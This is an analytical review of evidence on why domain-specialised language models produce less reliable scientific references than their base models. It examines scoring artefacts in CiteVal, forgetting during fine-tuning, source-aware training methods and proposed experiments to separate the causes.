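References are the only measure on which all seven specialised models did worse than their base models. The researchers write in their abstract that specialised models are less reliable "across all hallucination types and scientific domains", which is true of the group averages for the types of error they measured, but not of every pair of models. Certainty scores, which stand in for overclaiming, rose in some pairs and fell in others. The paired tests also pool all five fields, so they cannot show whether each model got worse in each field.

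The factual scores are also less reliable than CiteVal. Two annotators in each field judged 958 claims by GPT-4o-mini and Sonar. On claims that both thought worth checking, they agreed 72% of the time about whether the evidence supported the claim. OpenFActScore agreed with the human verdicts 61% of the time, which is barely better than chance given the uneven mix of verdicts. VeriScore agreed 69% of the time, but it probably benefited from the annotators working mainly from search results it had retrieved. In arts and humanities, it drew on Facebook more than any other website. The reference checker, which has the easier task of determining whether a title exists, was right 90% of the time in its own, much smaller hand check.

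### How training could do this

The most common explanation is catastrophic forgetting. Further training adjusts the same weights that hold what the model learned before, so it can overwrite that knowledge. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause. They also point to errors and outdated claims in scientific text, and to earlier findings that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know can make it hallucinate more. They did not test any of these explanations.

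References may be especially easy to damage in this way. A model can lose some precision about a topic and still write a sound paragraph, because there are many correct ways to describe silver nanoparticles, but a title allows almost no variation. The larger SciTulu fits this idea, since its CiteVal fell by 41% while the factual scores for its paragraphs stayed nearly the same. But the S1-Base and SciLitLLM models declined on both, so the idea explains only part of the data.

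A fine-tuned model may also use knowledge badly without having forgotten it. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares UltraMedical, a medically fine-tuned model, with a general-purpose model from the same Llama-3.1-8B family. UltraMedical did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. An analysis of the models' internal components found that UltraMedical put too much weight on a few components that respond to jargon, but found no sign that fine-tuning had reorganised what the model knew. The paper covers only one medical model and tests vocabulary, so it can only suggest what to look for in a study of references.

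### Whether other studies find the same

SciFactCheck appears to be the only published test that compares how well a specialised model and its base model cite scientific papers, so the case rests on it for this kind of reference.

Developers and evaluators do compare medical models with their bases, but not on the reliability of their references. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, three physicians rated each answer to a set of open-ended medical questions. They rated answers from MedGemma 4B, Google's medical model, as inaccurate 15.4% of the time, compared with 18.5% for its base, Gemma 3 4B. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Language-model judges scored MedGemma higher than Gemma when neither had source documents, but there was no significant difference when both had the relevant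 ones. *Medmarks* (2026) covers six recent medical models and reports gains over the general-purpose versions on most of its health datasets.

None of these results concerns references. The main results in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) cover medical questions, patient records and scans, but include no reference test. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models on biomedical references, but all of them came from general-purpose developers. A medical model could give better answers than its base model and still produce less reliable references, and nobody seems to have checked whether this happens. The medical results are, however, evidence against the wider claim that training on a field's texts makes a model less accurate in general.

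The nearest thing to a replication concerns general training rather than scientific fine-tuning. Naboulsi followed families of open models from raw next-word predictors through the usual instruction and preference training, and found that the share of answers with a fabricated reference rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Most of the models in SciFactCheck's base column have already been through that kind of training. Much of the rise also occurred because the raw models often cited nothing, so the result shows that later training can change how a model cites, but not that training on scientific text makes references less reliable.

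### Law points the other way

Legal researchers have tested models' references to statutes and court decisions with and without the extra training, and in these tests the training helped. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,988 questions about Chinese law. They counted a cited statute as correct only if its name, number and content all matched the real statute. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct statutes from 7.5% to 24.2% for Qwen2-7B and from 6.5% to 26.9% for GLM4-9B. They then used preference training, in which a model learns to favour a good answer over a faulty one of its own. After three rounds, GLM4-9B reached 38.4%.

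The training data explains much of this. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write answers to legal questions, looked up each statute it cited in a database of real ones, and had it correct the answers. They also had it write questions and answers about particular provisions. This gave them about 16,000 examples of the behaviour they wanted, a legal answer that cites a genuine statute. The science exercises described in the first section mostly ask for something else, such as a summary of a supplied paper. Even with the legal data, fine-tuning alone made the statutes that Qwen2-7B cited less relevant to the question, though preference training made up the loss.

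Han, Burgess and Shareghi (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-based Approaches to Legal Citation Prediction*, come closest to isolating the effect of training a model on a field's texts. They removed citations from Australian judgments and asked models to name the missing case. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on tens of thousands of such examples, named the right case 46.2% of the time. With continued pretraining on half a billion tokens of Australian law before the same fine-tuning, it reached 50.0%. The test passages came from the same collection as the pretraining texts, so those texts may have included some of the answers.

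Continued pretraining did little for models without that fine-tuning. Han and colleagues also tested two ready-made legal models, SaulLM-7B and SaulLM-54B, whose developers had included those Australian judgments in the training data. Even with a hint about why the court had cited the case, SaulLM-7B named the right case 0% of the time and SaulLM-54B 2.0%. The general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B did so 1.6% of the time with the same hint. Han and colleagues did not test the SaulLM models' base models without fine-tuning, so these results don't show whether the legal text improved or worsened recall.

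## The case that the loss comes from the test and the training recipe

A specialised model can lose points on CiteVal without inventing a larger share of its references, because giving fewer references also lowers the score. All seven specialised models gave fewer references than their base models. No one has shown that their training taught them which paper a fact came from. On this view, the seven losses reflect the way CiteVal is scored and a few particular training recipes, and are weak evidence about specialisation in general.

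### How much of the loss is volume

The prompt asked for relevant references without saying how many, so a model that gave two had followed the instruction. But because the scoring sets a target of five, two references score at most 0.57 even if both are real, and one scores at most 0.33. Longer lists also gain more from the checker's errors. The checker passes about a tenth of invented titles, so a model that invented every reference would score about 0.14 if it gave 12.5 per answer, the average for Qwen3-8B, and about 0.11 if it gave 5.9, the average for S1-Base 8B.

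The second and third columns come from Abu Ahmad and colleagues. The last column is a rough estimate based on their averages. Each cell gives the base model first and the specialised model second.

| Specialised model | References per prompt | Abstentions in 2,500 prompts | Estimated share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B | 1.1 to 0.2 | 1,223 to 91 | too few to estimate |
| SciTulu 70B | 5.1 to 2.1 | 7 to 7 | 30% to 30% |
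| OpenScholar 8B | 9.3 to 5.7 | 5 to 21 | 31% to 31% |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 8.0 to 5.6 | 1 to 230 | 20% to 20% |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 5.7 to 5.5 | 1 to 40 | 30% to 27% |
| S1-Base 8B | 12.5 to 5.9 | 3 to 110 | 19% to 15% |
| S1-Base 32B | 7.7 to 5.7 | 3 to 304 | 31% to 22% |

The estimate rearranges the short form of CiteVal, 2v/(n + 5), where v of n references are real:

share real ≈ CiteVal × (n + 5) / 2n

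This gives 31% for both OpenScholar (0.327 × 10.7 / 11.4) and its base model (0.400 × 14.3 / 18.6).

If these figures are roughly right, OpenScholar, SciLitLLM 7B and SciTulu 70B lost points mainly because they gave fewer references than their base models, not because they made up a larger share of them. The reader is still worse off, getting about 1.7 real references per answer from OpenScholar instead of 2.9 from its base model.

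This explanation fits SciLitLLM 14B less well. It gave almost as many references as its base model, yet its CiteVal fell from 0.323 to 0.278, so a lower average number can't account for the drop. But its lists varied much more in length (a standard deviation of 3.7 against 1.7), and uneven lists lower CiteVal. For example, a model whose references are 30% real scores about 0.30 if it always gives five, but averages 0.20 if it alternates between none and ten. A rough allowance for this removes most of the gap for SciLitLLM 14B and would probably put the specialised model slightly ahead in the three level pairs. Even with this allowance, S1-Base 32B remains well behind Qwen3-32B. The S1-Base models are therefore the best evidence that some specialised models really invent a larger share of their references.

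Abstentions score zero, but they explain less of the loss than their number would suggest. If we exclude the prompts on which S1-Base 32B abstained, its score rises from 0.231 to 0.263, still far below its base model's 0.373. For SciLitLLM 7B, the same change closes more than half of the gap with its base model, but that gap is much smaller. The count of abstentions also includes any answer from which the program extracted no reference, so some of those answers may contain references in a format the program could not read.

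The smallest pair of models provides almost no evidence about fabrication, because both so often copied the prompt's sample references. These copies count as neither references nor abstentions. SciTulu 7B averaged 0.2 references per prompt and abstained only 91 times, so at least seven in ten of its answers must have been copies.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues could settle much of this without rerunning any model, because they must have counted the real and total references in each answer to calculate CiteVal. They could publish a table of precision alone, meaning the share of each model's references that were real. If both models in a pair had the same precision, the specialised model had become briefer but no less reliable per reference. If the specialised model had lower precision, it had become more prone to invent references. The table should also include the number of references, since this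 varies so much between models.

Equal precision would not fully rule out a loss of knowledge in a specialised model. If a model tends to list its surest references first, a list of two should contain a higher share of real papers than a list of five. SciTulu 70B, with about 30% real in a list of two, may therefore be worse at recalling real papers than a base model with 30% real in a list of five. Asking every model for the same number of references would remove this problem.

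### What the recipes leave out

Little in the seven models' training would help them name a paper from memory. SciTulu's exercises supply the paper, SciLitLLM's developers wanted to filter out reference lists, and OpenScholar's developers relied on a search. Abu Ahmad and colleagues list no training step for S1-Base that links facts to their sources.

Practice at citing supplied passages does not fill this gap. *Cited but Unused* (2026) changed a value in every passage given to a model, so if the model still stated the original value, it must have drawn on its memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these remembered claims carried a citation to a passage that gave a different value. There were only 35 to 70 such claims per model, but all four models attached citations to them about as often as to claims taken from the passages. Three of the four also match the family and size of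 base models in Abu Ahmad's comparison.

### Training a model to name its sources

One remedy is to put the source into the training text at the point where the fact appears. Most scientific papers don't do this in a form a language model can use, because a numbered citation refers to a list that may be thousands of words away. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) replaced each citation with the cited paper's title and its first author's surname, placed between markers that open and close the reference. They then trained a model for Meta from scratch on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million papers. Ordinary next-word training therefore required the model to predict a paper's title from the sentence that cited it.

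The largest version of Galactica, with 120 billion parameters, named the right paper for 51.9% of 644 machine-learning methods and datasets, and for 69.1% of 110 concepts from other fields. On a harder test, which required it to fill in 1,869 citations removed from papers it had not trained on, it got 36.6% right. The best search tool tested, which the team had tuned on 10 million examples, got 8.2%. Smaller versions of Galactica did much worse than the largest. The version with 6.7 billion parameters, close in size to the smaller models in Abu Ahmad's comparison, got 23.0%, and the smallest got 7.1%.

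These results don't show how much the markers contributed, because Taylor and colleagues did not report the same tests for a model trained without them. The results also don't show how many of the wrong answers were papers that do not exist. Taylor and colleagues found that titles worked better than alphanumeric codes as identifiers, but made smaller models more likely to invent a reference. The smaller models also favoured widely cited papers, and this bias was weaker in larger models.

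Meta released a public demo of Galactica in November 2022 and took it down after three days. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported convincing articles with no research behind them, some of which credited real authors with papers that did not exist. According to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), researchers could still ask for the models. The demo let people request whole articles on any subject. The largest model was wrong nearly two times in three even when filling in one missing citation, a much narrower task.

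Galactica's markers help only with papers that other papers cite. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, instead gave every training document its own identifier. They continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100,000 synthetic documents that each mixed facts about several invented people. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with each answer followed by the identifier of its source, and tested it on questions about the other half, which had appeared only in pretraining.

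The identifier's position strongly affected how well the model learned to cite. The model learned very little about citing from one identifier at the beginning or end of a document, probably because it linked the identifier to the document as a whole and not to any single fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those answers. A single identifier at the end could work, but only if the model recited the rest of the document before giving it.

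Khalifa and colleagues had to make two other changes. They trained on several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order, because without these copies the model learned the facts but not where they came from. They also stopped the model from attending across document boundaries. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence to save computing time, and in early experiments this led the model to link an identifier with facts from neighbouring documents.

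Real documents are harder, because they rarely state a fact in a single sentence. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, 22,743 scientific papers and 7,182 fictional documents that were new to the models. One version of the training put a document's title at the end of each passage. Another added questions and answers written by language models. Some questions named a document and asked about its contents. Others required facts from two to four documents, and their answers gave a title after each claim.

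Huang and colleagues gave each model a short round of citation exercises, then asked it questions about particular documents. The table shows the percentage of each model's citations that gave the correct document, first for the scientific papers and then for the fictional documents.

| Continued pretraining | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 0.7 |
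| Documents with titles at the end | 2.4 / 2.4 | 2.3 / 2.0 | 3.6 / 1.9 |
| Questions and answers in both directions | 32.6 / 24.4 | 34.8 / 30.8 | 39.3 / 36.2 |

SciLitLLM and OpenScholar were built from models of these same families and sizes, so such models have enough capacity to link at least some facts to their sources. The method in the middle row, which is the closest to ordinary continued pretraining, achieved almost nothing. On the scientific papers, Qwen2.5-7B's answers scored 65.9 out of 100 for accuracy with no continued pretraining and 66.6 with the two-way questions. The questions taught the model to cite papers but did not noticeably improve its answers about them.

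In a test on the fictional documents, more passes over the same text did not help the model supply a title when it had only a question and its own answer, which is much closer to what a user would want. The share of titles it could supply fell from 7.8% to 6.0%, although it rose from 27.0% to 74.6% when the model had the full document. The two-way questions raised the question-and-answer share to 54.2%. Paraphrasing the documents also helped, but less than questions that made the model use the titles.

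None of these percentages is comparable with CiteVal. Khalifa's and Huang's teams both restricted the model's output to identifiers from a known list, so it could not fabricate a reference at all. It could still pick the wrong document, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for about two-thirds of its citations on the papers. A real but irrelevant paper may be harder for a reader to spot than an invented one. (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same papers, despite scoring 93 for the accuracy of its answers, but it had neither the list nor the training.)

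The method also works only for documents in the model's training text. Huang's fictional documents were new to the base models, but the researchers trained the models on them before the test. To add a newly published paper, a developer would have to generate questions about it and train again. Huang and colleagues used about seven tokens of synthetic text for every original token, to cover fewer than 23,000 papers. They treated those papers much alike, so their results don't show how the method would perform on a real literature, where a few papers have thousands of mentions and most have hardly any. Whether the links would hold across tens of millions of papers is an open question.

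Work on the idea continues with *Internalizer* (2026), which describes a way to convert documents into small additions to a model's weights. It tags each chunk with its document and position because later citation tasks are expected to need that information. Other researchers have given up on recall in favour of search. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to search for a missing reference and rewards it for choosing the paper that the original author cited. The model can choose only from papers it has found.

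### Separating the possible causes

The lack of source training explains why specialisation did not improve references, but not why they got worse, because the base models are not known to have had this training either. The base models had learned the references they could recall from ordinary text. For the S1-Base models in particular, something in the further training seems to have damaged that ability, and forgetting is an obvious possible cause.

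Hu and colleagues' results on Chinese statutes indicate that specialisation can help when the training includes the relevant skill, at least for a body of law far smaller than the scientific literature.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify a cause from their comparison, because the developers used different methods, chose and cleaned their texts differently, and mixed scientific and general material in different proportions. For example, about 95% of SciLitLLM's fine-tuning examples were general instructions, so a change in how many references it offers could come from those rather than from its scientific training. This is quite plausible, because general instruction training greatly changed how often models cited anything in Naboulsi's experiments.

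They also did not check whether the models' training data included the review papers behind their 2,500 concepts, though they think this is more likely for the scientific models. If anything, such overlap should have helped those models, which makes their lower scores harder to dismiss.

To find the cause, researchers would need an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient at a time. They would start every version of the model from the same weights and end with the same fine-tuning. Versions B to E would also train on the same number of tokens.

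| Version | Continued pretraining | What a comparison with the row above tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | |
| B | General text | Further training of any kind |
| C | Scientific papers without reference lists | Scientific content |
| D | The same papers with reference lists | Exposure to references |
| E | The same papers with questions linking facts to titles | Teaching the source |

If B lost as much as C, the scientific text would not be the cause. If C got worse and D did not, the likely cause would be the removal of reference lists. If E beat A, including on papers outside its training text, that would show that specialisation can improve references. If E beat A only on papers in its training text, it might have learned those papers while getting worse on everything else. Repeating the experiment with scientific instead of general fine-tuning exercises would separate the effect of the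 exercises from that of the text.

The test would prompt the model for exactly five references and allow it to decline. It would report precision, the number of references supplied and the number of refusals separately. It would also group the cited papers by whether they were in the training text and by how often other papers cite them.

Huang and colleagues have already run a small experiment of this type. They trained five versions of one model on the fictional documents, each on the same number of tokens but with different ways of attaching titles or numbers. All five scored lower on general trivia questions (49.2% to 51.2%) than the original model (56.0%). The version without titles scored 50.8%, so most of the drop came from further training on a narrow set of documents rather than from the labelling. The researchers did not test whether the models could still name papers that the original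 model could name.

The experiment would need a manageable amount of computing. Huang's longest run on a 7-billion-weight model took 320 GPU hours, so four runs of that length would need about 1,300. Abu Ahmad and colleagues used roughly 1,000, on a mixture of mostly older chips, to prompt and score existing models. An experiment of that size could not reproduce S1-Base's training on 170 million documents, so it might miss a loss that appears only at that scale.

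## What decides whether a model can recall a real reference

The seven specialised models may have scored below their base models because further training impaired their recall of references that the base models could produce. Alternatively, the training may have preserved that recall but added no new references, in which case the lower scores come mostly from shorter lists and other changes in behaviour.

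If specialised training damages recall, the model should fail to name some papers that its base model could name, starting with those it had learned least well. If training merely fails to add recall, the model should still be able to name those papers, but it should be no better than before at naming papers in the new training text. The same model could both lose old references and fail to gain new ones.

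No published study seems to have tracked how specialisation affects a model's recall of individual papers. The evidence on how frequency, field and publication date affect recall does come from tests on references, but those tests used general-purpose models. The fine-tuning experiments mostly test recall of other facts, such as which country a town is in.

### Papers that many others cite

The more often a reference appears in the training text, the more chances a model has to learn it. Outsiders can rarely count those appearances, so *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) uses citation counts instead. Of 100 computer-science references from GPT-4.1, 81 pointed to real papers. For these 81, the similarity between the model's version and the true record correlated strongly with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (r = 0.75). Similarity levelled off near its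 maximum at about 1,000 citations, which Niimi takes as a sign that the model has memorised references to highly cited papers almost word for word.

Niimi also split all 100 references at the median of 818 citations and found that the better-cited half was more accurate, averaging 1.25 points out of 2 against 0.73. This comparison is partly circular because a paper that does not exist has no citations, so the 19 fabricated references presumably all fell into the lower half. Without them, that half would average about 1.16. The correlation among real papers avoids this problem, but it covers only papers that GPT-4.1 named, so it doesn't measure what share of all papers with 100 citations the model could have named.

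Larger studies also find that models favour well-known work. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten commercially available models. The real papers they named had a median citation count of about 360 to 1,130, depending on the model, whereas Naser puts the typical paper in the four fields tested at 50 to 100. When Naser ran a prompt three times, 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two runs were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. We would expect this if the model has memorised the real papers and makes up the others afresh each time.

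Models also seem to name their best-learned papers first. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer-science topics. Errors were least common in the first two references of a list, rose sharply at the third and then levelled off. This supports the suspicion that a specialised model that lists fewer references may have lost knowledge, even when the same share of those references is real.

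### Fields with less to learn from

Naser found that the share of references counted as hallucinated varied widely by field, with 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes the differences to how much text is available for training. AI researchers post their work on open preprint servers and write about it on blogs, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. This explanation is plausible, but Naser did not measure how much text from each field the models had seen.

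These rates also include many errors in the metadata of real papers. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how well it matched a database record, and references below 80 failed. More than half of the failures scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search checked 75 references from that band and identified 71 as real papers. Counting the whole band as real would cut the overall failure rate from 42% to about 17%. Some of the difference between fields may therefore come from how accurately models cite real papers.

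Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, compared only titles, so their figures are closer to a count of fabricated references. They tested thirteen models on 40 fields within computer science. The average share of unmatched references across the models ranged from 28.8% in Computation and Language to 80.2% in Digital Libraries, a much smaller field. Even for DeepSeek, the most reliable model they tested, the share ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a category for leftover topics.

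The amount of text on a subject can't explain every result. Grok 4 fabricated all of its references in artificial intelligence, a field with an enormous literature. Xu and colleagues found that the model had mostly assembled these references from example papers in the prompt.

This is a problem for developers of specialised models because the fields where a general model most needs help often have the least text to learn from. Even with a field's journals added, the training data may contain each paper only once, plus a few mentions of it in reference lists. A paper with 20 citations would still be far below the level at which Niimi saw near-perfect recall.

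### Recent papers

Even in a well-covered field, a new paper has had little time to collect citations, and it may have appeared after the model's training cutoff. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, a study for software engineers who use models for literature reviews, tested requests for papers from a set period. With that restriction, the share of references confirmed as real fell from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o, from 9.0% to 1.4% for Qwen 2.5 14B and from 6.8% to 1.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, in addition to the drop for Claude Sonnet reported earlier.

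At most 2.6% of the models' references had a year outside the requested period. The models could produce dates in that period but not real papers to match, so checking only the dates would have found almost nothing wrong.

Every period in the study ended in 2025, and the median length was five years. The results therefore show that models do badly when asked for recent papers. They don't show that naming a period is harmful in itself. Testing that would require a comparison with requests for papers from, say, 1995 to 2000. Only 24 of the 144 questions came from software engineering and computer science, but the share of real references there averaged 13.2% over all the prompts, close to the 12.0% average for all six groups of fields.

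All ten models in Naser's study hallucinated more often when asked for "recent and influential" work (74.1%) than for "seminal and foundational" work (55.0%). Both rates are well above the study's overall 42%, so they probably cover only part of the data, and the finding that models do worse on recent work is more reliable than the exact rates. In Xu's experiment, the share of fabricated references rose from 27.6% among those dated 2000 to 98.8% among those dated 2025, partly because models tend to put recent years on the papers they invent. The 98.8% figure does not measure how many real 2025 papers the models had forgotten, most of which were probably not in their training data.

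### Where a wrong author or title arises

Chen and colleagues also looked inside a model to see where the errors come from. They first checked 108,000 references against OpenAlex and had a model with web search review the doubtful ones. Two annotators agreed with 93% of 200 sampled verdicts. Author lists were wrong most often. In lists of 15 references, no model got the authors right in more than 13.3% of its references.

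They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to predict whether a field it had written in a reference was wrong. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a wrong entry above a right one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. A wrong author list therefore produces different internal activity from a wrong year. In a second model, Mistral Small, probes trained on one field worked better on the others, so this difference may not hold across models.

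Chen and colleagues next looked for the neurons responsible for the errors. The model's layers contain 1.77 million of these small units, each of which adds to its layer's output. For every reference, they measured how much each neuron contributed relative to its layer's whole output. They then fitted a statistical model to predict errors from as few neurons as possible, and repeated this on 20 random half-samples. They kept a neuron only if it was picked in more than 60% of the half-samples and if higher activity went with more errors. No neuron met these criteria when they shuffled the labels as a check.

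Finally, they changed the activity of the selected neurons while the model wrote new references. The table shows how often the targeted field was correct.

| Field | Neurons selected | No change | Activity multiplied by 4 | Switched off | Random neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
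| Journal or venue | 51 | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the neurons made every field worse, so they can affect references. But Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison, and a fourfold increase in almost any neurons might do harm.

Switching the neurons off is the more interesting test, because an improvement could mean the model had stored the right answer and something was interfering with recall. Scores rose by about six points for titles and authors, barely changed for DOIs, and fell for years and venues. Each condition had only about 100 references, so six points is about six references. Switching off a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million also lowered the title score by 16 points, which is surprising and suggests that scores on this small sample vary a good deal for other reasons.

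It is also hard to tell from this result whether the model stores references. The model wrote a new list each time, so it may have switched to better-known papers instead of correcting the same ones. Even in the best case, more than three-quarters of the author lists were still wrong. Most of the correct names may not be stored in the model, or these neurons may have little to do with them.

### Whether fine-tuning damages what a model knew

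Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2, now an old model. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each of a large set of simple factual questions 170 times, with varied examples in the prompt. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on questions outside the training set.

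The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it began to get other questions wrong, and a straight line described the relationship well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy by roughly as much as learning a known one raised it. In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts. On questions that the original model had reliably answered, accuracy was still 95.6% at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% once the model had learned the whole training set.

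This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can damage existing knowledge, but the damage depends heavily on the amount of training. Most of it came late, and stopping after five to ten passes through the data avoided nearly all of it. Learning all the data took up to 50 passes. SciLitLLM's developers went through their scientific texts only once, but they were doing continued pretraining, which Gekhman and colleagues did not test. We therefore can't tell from the fine-tuning result how much knowledge such a run would destroy.

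Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which also supplied base models for SciLitLLM and OpenScholar. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. This drop did not occur when the training set contained only known facts. Training on 15,000 ordinary instructions instead of quiz questions caused a smaller loss, from 82.0% before training to 79.5% at the end.

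To test what makes a fact vulnerable to new training, the researchers also taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points after a million blended names, but by no more than four after a million codes. The amount of new material therefore mattered much less than its similarity to what the model had already learned.

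Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a store in which similar items share space. Roughly,

chance of forgetting a fact = g(m / (η × √(S/d)))

Here m is the margin by which the right answer beats the runner-up before training, η is the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and d is the number of dimensions the model uses to represent an item. S is the sum of the squared similarities between the old fact's subject and each new fact's subject. The function g falls as the quantity in brackets grows, so a fact is less likely to be forgotten if its margin is wide, and more likely if there are many new facts with similar subjects. The formula is meant to predict which facts are forgotten first, not how many.

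References look vulnerable on both counts, because titles within a field closely resemble one another and a rarely cited paper probably has a narrow margin to begin with. If so, training on a field's literature would put that field's lesser-known papers most at risk. This prediction comes from experiments on place names, and nobody seems to have tested it on papers.

A model can also fail to produce a fact that it still has. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of a set of true facts. The models trained on the lesser-known half scored 4 to 7 points lower, depending on the test. In a simulation, a gap appeared even though the model had seen every fact before fine-tuning and could still recite it in its original form.

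Ghosal and colleagues suggest that training on poorly learned facts makes a model rely less on a question's subject and more on its type. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, the model answers "actor" because that is a common answer. They proved for a very small model that this can hide a stored fact without erasing it, and that weakly stored facts are the easiest to hide. The equivalent for references would be a title that suits the topic but belongs to no paper.

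If unknown facts in the training answers cause the problem, removing them should help. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3 4B in *Stick to What You Know*. They split each training answer into single claims, tested the base model on every claim and deleted those it could not recall consistently, which removed about a fifth of the factual claims. When the resulting model wrote short biographies, 56.2% of its claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it refused 252 of 500 requests instead of 4, and the number of supported claims fell by half. A model trained this way to give references might invent far fewer but still score poorly on CiteVal because of its refusals.

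All of these experiments used general facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that earlier work relied mainly on closed-book questions and mixed several types of knowledge in training.

The specialised models only partly fit the damage account. The S1-Base models seemed to give a smaller share of real references than their base models. SciLitLLM also trained on a lot of new scientific text, but its share hardly changed.

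### Whether fine-tuning adds anything new

In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) studied what a model gains from fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library called Lamini, which they expected to be new to it. The model correctly answered about 80% of questions similar to its training examples. They then tested it on 39 names of functions and settings in the library. The purpose of 23 is clear from the name, as with "add_data", while the other 16 are harder to guess.

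The model could describe 20 of the 23 items with obvious names, but only 3 of the 16 newly introduced items with unusual names. Porwal and colleagues then gave the purpose of each item the model could describe and asked for its name. The model supplied 9 of the 20 obvious names and none of the 3 unusual ones, so the study's 0% recall of newly introduced, unusually named items rests on three cases. When the researchers offered the nine remaining names alongside similar invented ones, the model picked the right one only once.

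The sample is tiny, and the training adjusted only about 1% of the model's weights, which limits how much it could learn. Still, recalling an exact name from a description is much like recalling a paper's title from a claim. The result agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that models learned almost nothing from ordinary continued pretraining about which title a fact came from. Neither experiment shows whether the training caused the models to lose references they could already recall.

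### Comparisons that used references

Chen and colleagues made two comparisons that bear more directly on this question. The first compared the raw version of Qwen3-30B with the version trained to follow instructions. In lists of 15, the raw model got 32.5% of titles right and the instruction-trained model 34.4%. In lists of five, the raw model was slightly ahead. General instruction training therefore seems to have had little effect on this model's recall of references. Chen and colleagues asked every model for a fixed number of references, which avoids a problem in Naboulsi's comparison, where models differed in how often they cited.

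The second involved distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of another. DeepSeek had trained several Qwen models on worked reasoning from its R1 model. In lists of 15, the 14-billion-parameter version got 10.9% of titles right, compared with 29.1% for the ordinary instruction-trained Qwen of the same size. At 32 billion parameters, the gap was smaller for titles (35.8% compared with 40.2%) but large for DOIs (18.8% compared with 53.5%). Each comparison is between differently trained models from the same family, rather than one model before and after distillation, so something else in their training could be responsible. But S1-Base's developers also trained it on reasoning examples, and it showed the clearest fall in the share of real references. Training on reasoning may harm recall of references more than training on scientific text does, and its effect should be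 tested separately.

### The test that would decide

Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored whichever papers each model cited, so their results can't show whether recall of a particular paper differs between the two models in a pair. Researchers would have to select the papers in advance and ask both models about each one to test this.

Researchers could choose several thousand real papers from before the base model's training cutoff, covering different fields and citation counts. For each paper, they would describe its main finding and ask the base model for the title and first author, using ten differently worded prompts. The answers would show whether the model always, sometimes or never names the paper. The researchers would then give the specialised model the same prompts and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

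| Base model | Specialised model | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Names the paper | Names the paper | The reference survived |
| Names the paper | Fails | Training damaged the reference or hid it |
| Fails | Names the paper | Training added the reference |
| Fails | Fails | Training added nothing |

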